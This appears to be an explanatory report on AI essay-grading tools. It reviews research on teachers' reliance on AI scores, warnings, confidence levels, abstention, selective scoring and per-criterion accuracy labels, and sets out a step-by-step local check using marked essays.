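The participants were volunteers from five school systems who met the researchers every week, and they may have been more open to AI than most teachers. The study relied on surveys, discussions and usage logs and had no independent marks, so it can't show how many wrong scores the teachers corrected or how many they approved. The Greek teachers also doubted AI grading. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet they corrected harsh scores less when they were labelled "AI".

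Other studies have found resistance to AI. *Human or AI?* (2025), a study of design projects, found that teachers in Singapore preferred teaching assistants' scores to AI scores for six out of ten samples. Outside education, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average performance.

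The pilot teachers' preference for comments over scores also carries a risk, because a fluent comment can make a wrong score more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how people use ChatGPT's help with factual questions. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency. Similarly, an English teacher's students in the pilot questioned their grades because the comments were positive but the scores were low. Students and teachers don't get that clue when the comment and the score agree.

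### What a general disclaimer does

A vendor could try to prevent these mistakes in several ways.

| Method | What the history teacher might see |
|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check all scores." |
| Warning about one criterion | "This tool often misjudges historical accuracy." |
| Confidence level | "Historical accuracy: 3 (60% confident)" |
| Forced delay | No AI score until some time has passed or she has entered her own |

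The best tests of these methods come from outside education. The Greek team plans to study whether simple, low-cost measures change how teachers use AI tools. The AEA RCT Registry's *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* describes a planned trial in which about 1,500 teachers will choose grades under three conditions.

Vicente and Matute (2026) tested general disclaimers in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, using three experiments with an imaginary medical test. Participants judged whether an image contained more dark or light cells, which almost everyone could do without help. The AI's advice was correct for most images but always wrong for one type. The table shows how often participants misjudged that type while they had the advice.

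| Experiment | Participants | Message about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | None | 29% |
| 1 | | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% |
| 1 | | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% |
| 2 | 198 | None | about 30% |
| 2 | | AI can be biased and make mistakes | about 17% |
| 3 | 243 | None | 35% |
| 3 | | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| 3 | | Same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

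The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment but made hardly any difference in the third, although the wording was the same and the task was almost the same. In the third, people who worked without the AI did far better than either group that had its advice. The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had seen the warning made errors on 15% of these images, compared with 24% for those who hadn't.

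The first experiment suggests that vendors should state error rates instead of accuracy rates, but the evidence is weak. The 13% and 20% groups did not differ significantly from each other.

A warning can also make people reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects. Their 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They gave an answer, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes deliberately wrong, and answered again. The researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from the first answer, and calculated

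appropriate reliance ratio = (share of good advice followed) / (share of bad advice followed)

A ratio of 1 means that people accept bad advice as often as good advice, so they can't tell the two apart. Suppose the history teacher accepts 90% of correct scores and 60% of wrong ones, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If a warning lowers these figures to 60% and 40%, she accepts fewer wrong scores but is no better at spotting them, because she also accepts fewer correct ones and the ratio is still 1.5.

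Bo and colleagues found that a plain disclaimer reminding people to verify the advice improved the ratio on the logic questions. The other two methods did not, and none of the three improved it on the jars. However, each person answered only four questions. A teacher grading thirty essays on five criteria would see the same disclaimer beside 150 scores, and Bo and colleagues caution that people learn to ignore repeated warnings.

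Making the disclaimer more prominent may not help. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey of 52 people, found no significant difference between small print, bold print and a banner at the top. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest and trusted it more. But people's reports of their own reactions are doubtful evidence. Participants who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 on average, close to the 3.26 given by those who had seen the banner.

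### A warning about one criterion

In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published 18 guidelines for designing AI products. The first two were to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. A general disclaimer, like Writable's pop-up, doesn't show which criteria the tool can grade or how well it grades each one.

The nearest test of a more specific warning is older and comes from outside education. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that they believed was 90% accurate, and some had the same advice plus warnings on the types of item where the AI did badly. The warnings gave the AI's accuracy on those items, which was only 40% or 20%.

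The effect of the warnings depended on whether people could act on them. The AI had trouble with two kinds of woodpecker, and people who saw only its advice identified them less accurately than people working alone. Adding the warning removed this difference. On the fake reviews, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the items they covered. For one type of review, people could have been right four times out of five by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer, but they evidently didn't do this consistently. On the satellite images, people were about 90% accurate without help, and neither the AI nor the warnings changed overall accuracy.

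A warning about historical accuracy could be useful to a history teacher, because she can check a date or an event. A warning that the tool misjudges "sophistication" would help her less if she isn't sure what a sophisticated essay looks like. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that warnings give people something to act on, stay short, and cover only common or serious problems, so that people don't ignore them.

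The warnings also tended to make people rely more on the AI for items without a warning, which was sensible because the AI was right on 95% of those items. Similarly, if a grading tool warned about one criterion, a teacher might trust its scores on the other four more. That would be a mistake if the vendor had never tested those criteria, so the tool would need to distinguish "tested and accurate" from "not tested".

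### Confidence levels and delays

A confidence level can vary from essay to essay, so it could in theory show a teacher which scores to check. It is useful only if it matches the tool's real accuracy. For example, about 60% of the scores that a tool labels as 60% confident should match a trusted marker's.

Bo and colleagues tested a related method that highlighted words the model had given a low probability when writing its advice. Words below about 37% were marked in strong red, and other words below about 61% in pink. These probabilities measure how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely its answer is to be right. Of the three methods, highlighting affected people's reliance least, and on the jar task it made them less willing to adopt good advice fully.

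High confidence can discourage checking. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people generally gave AI predictions too little weight, but they put in less effort when the AI seemed confident. If teachers responded the same way, they would put the least effort into checking a tool that was confidently wrong about historical accuracy, even though its scores would most need checking.

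Labeling a score as low-confidence may not stop teachers from relying on it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, so low confidence did help identify questions that needed a person. But when people saw the model's output for these questions, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Grading tools may therefore serve teachers better by hiding low-confidence scores than by labeling them as doubtful.

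A forced delay would give the teacher time to form her own view. *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of chatbots and disinformation, suggests that developers could impose a waiting time to encourage analytical thinking, but it didn't test one. The closest evidence is the third method in Bo and colleagues' experiment, which gave people the AI's reasoning without its final answer, so they had to work it out themselves. On both tasks, this made people better at keeping their own answer when the advice was bad. They also took much longer, and on the jar task they were more likely to ignore good advice.

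A ten-second delay before each of 150 scores would add 25 minutes per class for the history teacher, and she could spend that time looking at another tab. Delaying only the historical accuracy scores would add five minutes, but the vendor would first have to know that those were the scores to delay.

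## Refusing a criterion or declining to score

A grading tool can leave a criterion's row empty instead of showing a doubtful score. It can refuse the criterion when the teacher types it in, before reading any essays, or decline to score it on a particular essay.

| | Entry check | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Once, when the teacher saves the rubric | During scoring, for each essay and criterion |
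| What it needs | Test results for known criteria, and a list of the material each criterion depends on | An answer that means "cannot assess", and a rule for when to use it |
| How it fails | Passes a criterion because its name resembles a tested one, or blocks a new one that would have worked | Lets a confident wrong score through, or withholds a correct one |
| What the teacher sees | A message beside the criterion | A blank row with a reason |

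### Sorting criteria at entry

An entry check would sort criteria as tested, untested, or not assessable from the material supplied. The history teacher's rubric might produce these results.

| Criterion | Group | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Tested on history essays by students of the same age | Accept |
| Historical accuracy | Untested | Warn, and ask for a list of correct dates and events |
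| Improvement since the last draft | Not assessable from the new draft alone | Refuse until she uploads the old draft |

Criteria that depend on missing material are the easiest to catch. The software could prompt the teacher to list the files a criterion depends on, then check that they are attached. Canvas's check for missing titles and descriptions would not catch missing files.

Software can also check that there is something to grade. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 72B, an older model from Alibaba, on students' answers to science questions. When the answers were replaced with fixed text, such as "solution" or "I don't know", the model rejected more than 90% of the replacements. In some other cases, it filled in a correct explanation from the reference answer and gave credit for it. A minimum word count would catch one-word answers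 before they reached the model.

Deciding whether a criterion has been tested is hard because a test result applies only to one wording, one scale, one kind of work and one version of the model. If a vendor has tested "factual accuracy" on science answers, a tool that checks new criteria by matching their names might accept "historical accuracy" for essays, even though nobody has tested it.

A tested criterion can also have a serious weakness. *Autorubric* reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of each reply in 100 artificial chatbot conversations. The model chose the right category for 81% of the replies. But it caught 70% of the replies that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long, so it would give little help to a teacher who wanted to discourage padding.

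A program can't determine from the wording alone whether a criterion will work. The Autorubric software scores each criterion separately, but it doesn't check that a criterion describes only one quality, so it would accept "accurate and well-written" as a single criterion. Checking that criteria measure what they are meant to measure is "an open problem", according to *Autorubric*. A vendor could ask a language model whether it can judge a criterion, but its answer would be another AI judgement that somebody would have to test.

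For an untested criterion, the tool could offer a simpler scale instead of refusing. Qwen's labels matched the human labels on 76% of the science answers when the only options were correct and incorrect, but on only 57% when there were five. Cohen's kappa also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. For historical accuracy, asking whether the answer contains a serious factual error, yes or no, may therefore be safer than using a five-point scale, though it would give the student less information.

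### A "cannot assess" answer

A grading model can abstain only if the answer format allows it. In Autorubric, the model can judge a yes-or-no criterion as met, not met or "cannot assess". For criteria with several levels, the software adds a similar option by default.

The default prompt instructs the model to "use rarely" the "cannot assess" answer, and gives missing attachments and garbled text as examples of when it applies. The model should not use it when it can make "a reasonable inference" or when the work fails the criterion. These rules discourage the model from skipping difficult essays, but they also rule out "cannot assess" in many cases that would worry the history teacher. If a student quotes an obscure figure for the size of the Russian army in 1914, the model can probably infer whether the figure is plausible, so the prompt steers it towards giving a score.

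The software also needs a rule for the total. Suppose an essay meets three of five equally weighted criteria and fails one, and the model can't assess the last. Autorubric offers four settings:

| Setting | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the criterion (default) | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| Partial credit, here one half | 3.5 / 5 | 70% |
| Zero | 3 / 5 | 60% |
| Fail | 3 / 5 | 60% |

The same abstention can therefore lower the student's score by 15 percentage points or not at all, depending on a setting that the teacher may never see. If the model can't assess any of the criteria, perhaps because the student's file is unreadable, skipping them all leaves nothing to average. Autorubric's formula then gives a total of 0, the same as for a student who failed every criterion.

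Gradebooks can cause a similar problem. RCampus' *Unscored rubric criteria*, a help page for a rubric tool used by teachers, explains that a criterion without a score gets zero points. This makes sense when a student hasn't done the work, but if an AI grading tool sent its blanks to a gradebook with this rule, students would lose marks because of the tool's limits. By contrast, Inspect, a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) program for testing AI models, records a missing verdict as "not a number" and can store a reason with it, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*.

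### How often AI judges abstain

AI judges rarely decline to score when they have the option. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had each judge make the same 5,003 judgements in September and October 2026, each applying one criterion to one text. The texts came from nine collections, or panels, with human ratings, and included chemistry answers, essays by English learners, conversations and chatbot replies.

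Three of the judges were fast, low-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer but write no comment.

None of the five abstained on any of the 1,225 yes-or-no judgements about chemistry answers and health advice. On the other 3,778 judgements, abstentions ranged from 12 for Luna to 36 for the Decider, or about 1% at most.

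Most of these abstentions concerned one criterion, whether a chatbot "is able to recover from errors that it makes". The question hardly applies to a conversation without errors, and human raters could mark it as not applicable. Jev abstained on all 7 conversations where at least two raters did so, on 7 of the 8 where one did, and on 3 of the 10 where none did. This pattern is close to what a teacher would want. But Jev scored the other 8 conversations "no", and the human label was never "no".

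Another criterion was whether a reply made good use of a given fact, but three of the conversations included no fact. The human raters passed all 18 affected replies, while each of the three language models failed 12 or 13 of them. The models could have answered "cannot assess", but none did so more than twice on the whole panel. Gemini commented "No fact was provided" on one reply but still failed it. If a teacher forgot to attach the sources for an essay, her students could lose marks for "use of sources" in the same way.

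The wording of the option to decline may matter. The yes-or-no criteria came with an instruction to use the option rarely, while criteria with several levels offered "Cannot assess / not applicable". The panels also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't show how much the wording mattered.

### Coverage and accuracy

In selective scoring, the developer sets the tool to withhold every score whose confidence falls below a threshold, rather than relying on the model to abstain. A vendor should report both coverage, the share of items that the tool scores, and the error rate, the share of those scores that are wrong, because a tool can achieve a very low error rate by scoring very few items.

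Suppose a tool scores 100 items and gets 80 right. It then withholds the 20 scores with the lowest confidence, of which 10 are right. That leaves 80 scores, 70 of them right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5% and the error rate falls from 20% to 12.5%. Coverage is 80%. In general,

accuracy on the scored items = (a − wb) / (1 − w)

where a is the accuracy on all items, w is the share withheld and b is the accuracy on the withheld items. Here this gives (0.80 − 0.20 × 0.50) / 0.80 = 0.875.

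If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the withheld scores are as accurate as the rest, so b equals a and accuracy stays at 80%. Either way, the teacher has to mark 20 items herself. She replaces 10 wrong scores if confidence is useful but only about 4 if it isn't, the same as if she had picked 20 items at random.

To test how informative confidence is, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct score has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information. Only the decision models returned confidence figures. On six of the seven panels with graded scales, the result was 0.57 to 0.70 for Jev and 0.60 to 0.78 for the Decider. On the learners' essays, the closest to classroom grading, it was 0.49 for Jev and 0.52 for the Decider.

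The table shows how often Jev matched the human rating at different levels of coverage.

| Panel | All scores | Most confident 75% | Most confident 50% | Most confident 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions posted online | 68.7% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 88.9% |
| Single turns in a conversation | 61.5% | 69.1% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| Chatbot replies | 48.6% | 54.5% | 56.8% | 60.2% |
| Learners' essays | 13.4% | 12.3% | 13.2% | 14.5% |

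Withholding half the scores raised accuracy by almost 16 points on the online answers but had no benefit on the essays.

Jev's accuracy on the essays was so low mainly because it scored them too harshly, usually by about one level. Adding one level to every score would have raised its accuracy from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% agreement between the two human raters. The researchers worked out this adjustment after seeing the results, so a new set of essays might need a different one. Still, a simple correction can fix an error that affects nearly every score, which a confidence threshold can't do.

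Confidence can also fail to identify wrong scores on one criterion when it works on the others. On the online answers, Jev's overall figure was 0.70, but for factual accuracy it was 0.41, so its confidence tended to be slightly higher when it was wrong. Withholding its least confident scores on that criterion would tend to make the remaining scores less accurate. However, some of the human ratings may have been wrong. Two of the three raters gave the top level for accuracy to an answer claiming that an SD card doesn't need a power supply, while Jev and the three language models all marked it down.

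### Confident errors and constant guesses

Selective scoring lets confident errors through, and a second model is unlikely to catch them. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven panels with graded scales, 84 in all, and checked how the three language models had judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). If their errors were independent, they would have done so about half the time. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

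Some of Jev's confident errors may not be clear mistakes. Of the 72 on items that several people had rated, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62. But a teacher who used one of the language models to check Jev's confident scores would have had almost no warning that people might disagree about them.

Sending the uncertain scores to a second model didn't help much either. Replacing Jev's low-confidence judgements with those of one of the three language models raised accuracy to at most 2.7 points above the best single judge, even with the threshold that worked best on the same data. A person therefore probably needs to score the work when the tool withholds a score.

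High accuracy on the remaining scores can also be little better than guessing. In the panel of chatbot replies, human raters had scored each reply on four qualities, using five levels for each. A constant guess, which always gives the most common level for each quality, matched the human score 60.0% of the time. Jev matched it 48.6% of the time and the language models 39.2% to 54.6%, although chance could explain the best language model's shortfall. Jev's most confident quarter of scores was 60.2% accurate, barely above the constant guess's accuracy on the whole panel. The Decider reached 63.1%, but its training data included ratings from the same collection.

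The constant guess has a QWK of 0, like the tool that gives every essay 16, while Jev and the language models have a QWK of about 0.3. A vendor that advertises the accuracy of its confident scores should therefore also publish the accuracy of a constant guess on the same items.

### Withholding scores when repeated runs disagree

When a language model returns no probabilities, a tool can measure confidence by how often repeated runs agree. Deng and colleagues ran Qwen ten times on each science answer and withheld the score unless enough runs agreed. The table compares their loosest and strictest rules.

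| Labels to choose from | Runs that had to agree | Coverage | Accuracy on scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6 of 10 | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | 10 of 10 | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | 6 of 10 | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | 10 of 10 | 54% | 64.1% |

Stricter rules improved accuracy in both cases, but the tool lost much more by withholding scores with five labels than with two. Judging by the figures, about 52% of the extra scores withheld under the stricter rule were right with two labels, and about 53% with five. With two labels, a coin flip would be right almost as often, so the tool lost little by withholding them. With five labels, the withheld scores were only about 11 points less accurate than the ones it kept. A person would have to mark 46 of every 100 answers, and about 19 of the tool's 54 remaining scores would be wrong.

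Agreement between runs still measures only consistency. Qwen often classified irrelevant answers as partially correct, and if all ten runs made this mistake, the wrong score would pass even the strictest rule. The method is also expensive, since ten runs would take 1,500 requests if each of the history teacher's 150 scores needed a separate request.

### The cost to teachers

Withholding even a small share of scores can leave a teacher with many essays to read. If a tool withholds 15 of the history teacher's 150 scores and they fall on 15 different essays, she has to read half the class's essays to fill in one row on each. If it refuses to score historical accuracy at all, she has 30 rows to fill in, but she knows this in advance and can read every essay with that one question in mind.

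Leaving some essays unscored on a criterion is worth the trouble only if the blanks show the user where the tool is likely to be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch advise checking confidence separately for each criterion before relying on it. If a vendor finds that confidence doesn't help predict errors on a criterion, it should score that criterion on every essay or on none, depending on how accurate the scores are overall.

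Strict entry checks would also block useful criteria. A teacher might want to know whether students used the two sources from Tuesday's lesson, which no vendor will have tested. If she uploads the sources, a language model may judge this quite well. A tool that refused every untested criterion would have blocked the 103 that Baumartz and colleagues studied, most of which gave encouraging results. It would also bring back the fixed list of categories in ETS's Criterion. Refusal makes most sense when the necessary material is missing or when tests have shown that the scores are poor. For other untested criteria, a warning would still let teachers use them.

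Teachers may also reword a refused criterion until the tool accepts it. Suppose a check wrongly passes an unsuitable criterion 10% of the time, and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

or about 41%. The successful wording may also be worse than the original. If the tool refuses "historical accuracy" but accepts "knowledge of the period", the teacher gets a score for a vaguer quality and no longer sees a warning. A refusal that gives the reason, such as "upload a list of correct dates and events", would at least direct her towards a change that could improve the score.

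She could also paste the essays and the rubric into a general chatbot, which will probably score every row. She would lose any warnings the grading tool provided, and her students' work might go to a service that the school hasn't approved. These risks are a reason for a tool to offer something useful when it refuses to give a number. If the criterion is historical accuracy, it could list the dates and factual claims in each essay for the teacher to check.

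## Publishing accuracy for each criterion and checking it locally

A vendor can't test every criterion teachers might type, but it could publish results for the ones it has tested and help teachers check the rest. For example, if a vendor tested the fifty criteria its customers use most, the rubric could show a short accuracy label beside each of them. Beside any other criterion, it would show the words "not tested" and a button for checking the tool on essays the teacher has already marked.

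### What a label could contain

The history teacher might see something like this for two of her criteria. All the figures are imaginary.

| | Organisation | Historical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Tested | Not tested |
| Sample | 400 history essays from eight schools | None |
| Students | Aged 13 to 15, mostly native English speakers | None |
| Human scores | 1 to 5, standard deviation 0.9 | None |
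| Two teachers compared | Same score on 58%, QWK 0.70 | Unknown |
| Tool and teacher compared | Same score on 51%, QWK 0.61 | Unknown |
| Direction of error | 0.3 points too low on average, 0.6 on the best essays | Unknown |
| Essays the tool failed to score | 2% | Unknown |
| Model and date | Exact model version, tested 3 November 2026 | None |
| Suggested action | Check low scores for strong writers | Test the tool on essays you have marked |

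The comparison between two teachers shows her how much disagreement to expect between people.

Knowing the direction of a tool's errors can be more useful than knowing its error rate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points. The model got 4.7% of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong, almost always in the student's favour. It credited 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but overlooked only 0.1% of those present. A teacher who knew this could check only the points the tool had credited. The errors were also concentrated, with 25 of the 85 falling on five of the 130 checklist lines.

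The label should include failures because they can change the accuracy figure a lot. Claude's output was unusable for 30 of Zhu's 210 answers. With a pass mark of five points, its pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the other 180. Counting the failures as errors lowers its accuracy to 79.5% of all 210.

The choice of agreement measure also affects how accurate a tool looks. In *Autorubric*'s test on chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human answer 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On the criteria with several levels, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. A vendor could make the two kinds of criteria look equally accurate by publishing exact agreement for yes-or-no criteria and agreement within one level for the others.

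*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university exams, separately reports agreement with human marks, consistency, and the accuracy of written feedback. This follows the researcher Emirtekin's recommendation to report a profile of results instead of one summary figure.

If the teacher changed "organisation" to "organisation and use of paragraphs", the software should replace the figures with "not tested".

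### Three proposals for documenting AI judges

Researchers have proposed several ways to document AI judges, mainly for people who use the judges to evaluate other AI systems. A vendor would have to adapt these methods for teachers.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) offers 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM as a judge, grouped on five cards covering the context, the criteria, trial runs, the final set-up and the evaluation of the results. The questions cover how the user chose and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss, which model version the user ran and when, and whether the report includes results that are not averaged together. For a system that stays in use, they also cover plans for maintaining or retiring it.

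Question 12 is "Should the concept be evaluated at all?" A company that planned to rate students' communication from their eye contact would have to answer this before it reported how accurately its software tracked their eyes. Question 16, which is also relevant to custom criteria, is whether the user has validated a criterion's definition in the context of the task when its meaning depends on that task.

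The cards set no minimum standard. A vendor could answer all 45 questions honestly and still sell a tool that judges historical accuracy badly, although a careful reader of the answers could find this out. Chehbouni and colleagues built the cards around text summaries, safety training and data labelling, and caution that the questions may not suit every other use.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Judge Datasheet, which reports the results of controlled tests of an AI judge. One result is how often the judge prefers one of two answers when they are identical or both blank. The title compares this to the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. The researchers also wrote sets of answers in which each answer contained everything in the previous one plus one more required point, so they knew which answer was better without asking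 anyone to mark them.

In a test of three older models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in 67% of comparisons between identical or blank answers, while Qwen2.5 32B never did. When one answer had a single extra point, Llama chose it 61% of the time and Qwen 94%.

In the tests, Qwen picked a winner in 26% of comparisons between answers that made the same points in different words. A stricter instruction to call such pairs ties cut this to zero, but Qwen then chose the better answer in only 50% of comparisons where one answer made an extra point, and called the rest ties. The instruction made Qwen less likely to pick a winner but no better at detecting small differences.

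A vendor could run tests like these on a custom criterion without any human marks. For historical accuracy, the software could insert one to five false dates into a correct essay and check that the score falls. This would be much harder for "argues persuasively", because persuasiveness doesn't come in countable units. Passing the test also wouldn't show that the tool agrees with teachers about real essays. Usami and colleagues used artificial answers and had no human ratings.

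Zhu proposes four lines to accompany any deployed judge:

- a description of the test answers, including how many there were and how much their correct scores varied
- each reliability figure, next to the figure that perfectly correct marking would give
- a clear name for one index, Φ(λ), so that nobody compares it with accuracy
- how often the judge wrongly gives credit and wrongly withholds it, overall and for each line of the checklist

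| Proposal | Form | Needs trusted marks? | Most useful for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLJ Cards | 45 questions | For some answers | Deciding whether and how to score a quality | How accurate is accurate enough |
| Judge Datasheet | Controlled tests | No | Finding faults before anyone has marked an essay | Whether the scores match teachers' scores |
| Zhu's reporting lines | Four lines of figures | Yes | Showing how often the judge errs, and in which direction | Whether the quality was worth scoring |

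Zhu's fourth line is closest to what a teacher needs, and a vendor could put it on a label almost unchanged. The datasheet's tests could provide some of the missing information about untested criteria.

### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Zhu's other three lines are there because some reliability figures depend more on the set of answers than on the judge. These figures need no human marks, so they are cheap to publish. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which dates from 1937 and measures whether the items on a test rank people consistently:

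KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²)

K is the number of points on the checklist, p is the share of answers that get credit for a given point, and s² is the variance of the total scores.

Zhu built the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on every point was certain. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A vendor that published a "reliability of 0.52" would make the judge look mediocre, although a perfect judge would have scored almost the same.

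The formula explains why. Each of the ten points appeared in about half the answers, so Σp(1 − p) was about 2.5. The correct totals had a variance of about 4.7, which gives

10/9 × (1 − 2.5/4.7) = 0.52

without any errors by a judge. If the answers had been more alike, with a variance of 2.5, perfect marking would have produced a KR-20 of 0. With a variance of 7.5, it would have been 0.74.

In Zhu's simulations, a judge that was wrong on 4.7% of its verdicts had an average reliability (KR-20) between 0.01 and 0.68, depending only on how varied the answers were. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% could both get about 0.45 if the second graded a more varied set. A vendor could therefore improve its published reliability by choosing more varied answers.

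The near-perfect match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 was partly luck. If Claude's errors had been independent of each other, they would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but they were clustered in ways that raised it again. The experiment also had only one judge and 13 usable questions. Zhu's general point doesn't depend on the match, because the formula doesn't separate the judge's errors from real differences between the answers.

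Φ(λ) is easily mistaken for the chance of a correct pass-or-fail decision because it runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the pass mark. Claude's decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time at four pass marks, while Φ(λ) was between 0.52 and 0.74. Even for the correct verdicts, Φ(λ) was only 0.54 to 0.68.

Zhu finds a related problem in the study by Choi and colleagues, which required at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality to reflect real differences between texts. Any judge will find this threshold harder to meet when the texts are similar in quality, so the texts may have caused some of the failures. Correlation and QWK also tend to rise when essays vary more in quality, which is why the label above includes the standard deviation of the human scores.

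### A local check, step by step

Published accuracy figures can't replace a check on essays from a teacher's own students, even if the vendor has tested the criterion well. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, tests 27 versions of a prompt with each of three models on 153 psychology essays from three UK universities. The table shows the typical error in marks out of 100, calculated so that large errors count more.

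| University | Best model and prompt | Average mark given to every essay | Worst model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| B | 9.7 | 11.4 | 13.9 |
| C | 6.4 | 7.0 | 10.2 |

The worst combination at each university did worse than giving every essay the same mark. The best combination also varied between universities, with Gemini 3 Flash doing best with the full rubric at University A and with no rubric at University C. The researchers picked the best and worst combinations using the same essays on which they measured the errors, so the real gaps between them are probably smaller. But a department that copied another university's prompt could not have been sure it suited its own essays.

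To check her criterion for historical accuracy, the history teacher could follow these steps:

1. Fix the exact wording, the scale and any reference material, such as a list of correct dates.
2. Choose thirty essays at random from last year's classes. Add a few awkward cases, such as a fluent essay with invented facts, but leave them out of the averages.
3. Score all the essays on this criterion before looking at the tool's scores. If possible, have a colleague score them separately.
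4. Run the tool with the settings it will have in class, and count the essays it fails to score.
5. Subtract the teacher's score from the tool's score for each essay, then calculate the average and standard deviation of these differences.
6. Reread the essays with the largest differences, since some of the mistakes may be the teacher's.
7. Decide whether to use the tool's scores, correct them or mark the criterion by hand.

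The thirty essays form an anchor set that she can reuse. Its mix of random and difficult cases follows a recommendation by Chehbouni and colleagues. If she changes the wording after seeing the results, she should test the new version on different essays, because a wording chosen to fit these thirty will look better on them than it is.

A teacher with only one class of thirty saves no time by marking thirty essays to check a tool. The check makes sense if several classes will use the criterion, or if a department shares the work.

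### What thirty essays can and can't show

Suppose the tool's scores are 0.6 points higher than the teacher's on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The margin of error for the average is

1.96 × 0.8 / √30 = 0.29

so the tool is probably between 0.31 and 0.89 points too generous. That is precise enough to act on.

She also wants to know whether the tool puts the essays in the right order. Suppose the correlation between its scores and hers is 0.5. The usual 95% range for a correlation r from n essays is

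tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

which here runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. At the bottom of this range, the tool barely separates accurate essays from inaccurate ones. At the top, it does about as well as one trained rater predicting another on the American school essays. She would need about 220 essays to narrow the range to between 0.39 and 0.59. A small check can therefore reveal that a tool is harsh or generous long before it can show that the ranking is sound.

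The harsher a tool is, the sooner a check reveals it. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports how many essays the researchers needed, starting with five and adding five at a time, before the 95% range for the average difference excluded zero. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B on two batches of essays for each criterion.

| Score | Average difference, names only | Essays needed | Average difference, full rubric | Essays needed |
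|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −1.04 | 5 and 5 | −0.95 | 5 and 5 |
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 70 and 85 | −0.55 | 10 and 5 |
| Organisation | −0.24 | 525 and 25 | −0.40 | 155 and 15 |
| Content | +0.18 | 95 and 100 | +0.02 | 340 and never |
| One overall score | −0.39 | 20 and 20 | −0.05 | 515 and 1,460 |

The pattern follows from the margin of error. If the differences have a standard deviation of s, the range will typically just exclude an average difference of b when the number of essays is

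n = (1.96s / b)²

With s at 0.8, that is 3 essays for a difference of a full point, 10 for half a point, 62 for 0.2 points and 984 for 0.05 points. A teacher would need about twice as many to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

So a teacher checking thirty essays would easily have found the model's harshness on grammar but probably missed its smaller bias on content. Missing a bias of 0.02 points does no harm, but finding no bias doesn't show that the scores are accurate. With the full rubric, the content scores were almost exactly right on average, yet their QWK was only 0.41.

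The results for organisation are another reason to check accuracy locally. With the same model and the same wording, the researchers needed 525 essays to detect a bias in one batch and 25 in the other.

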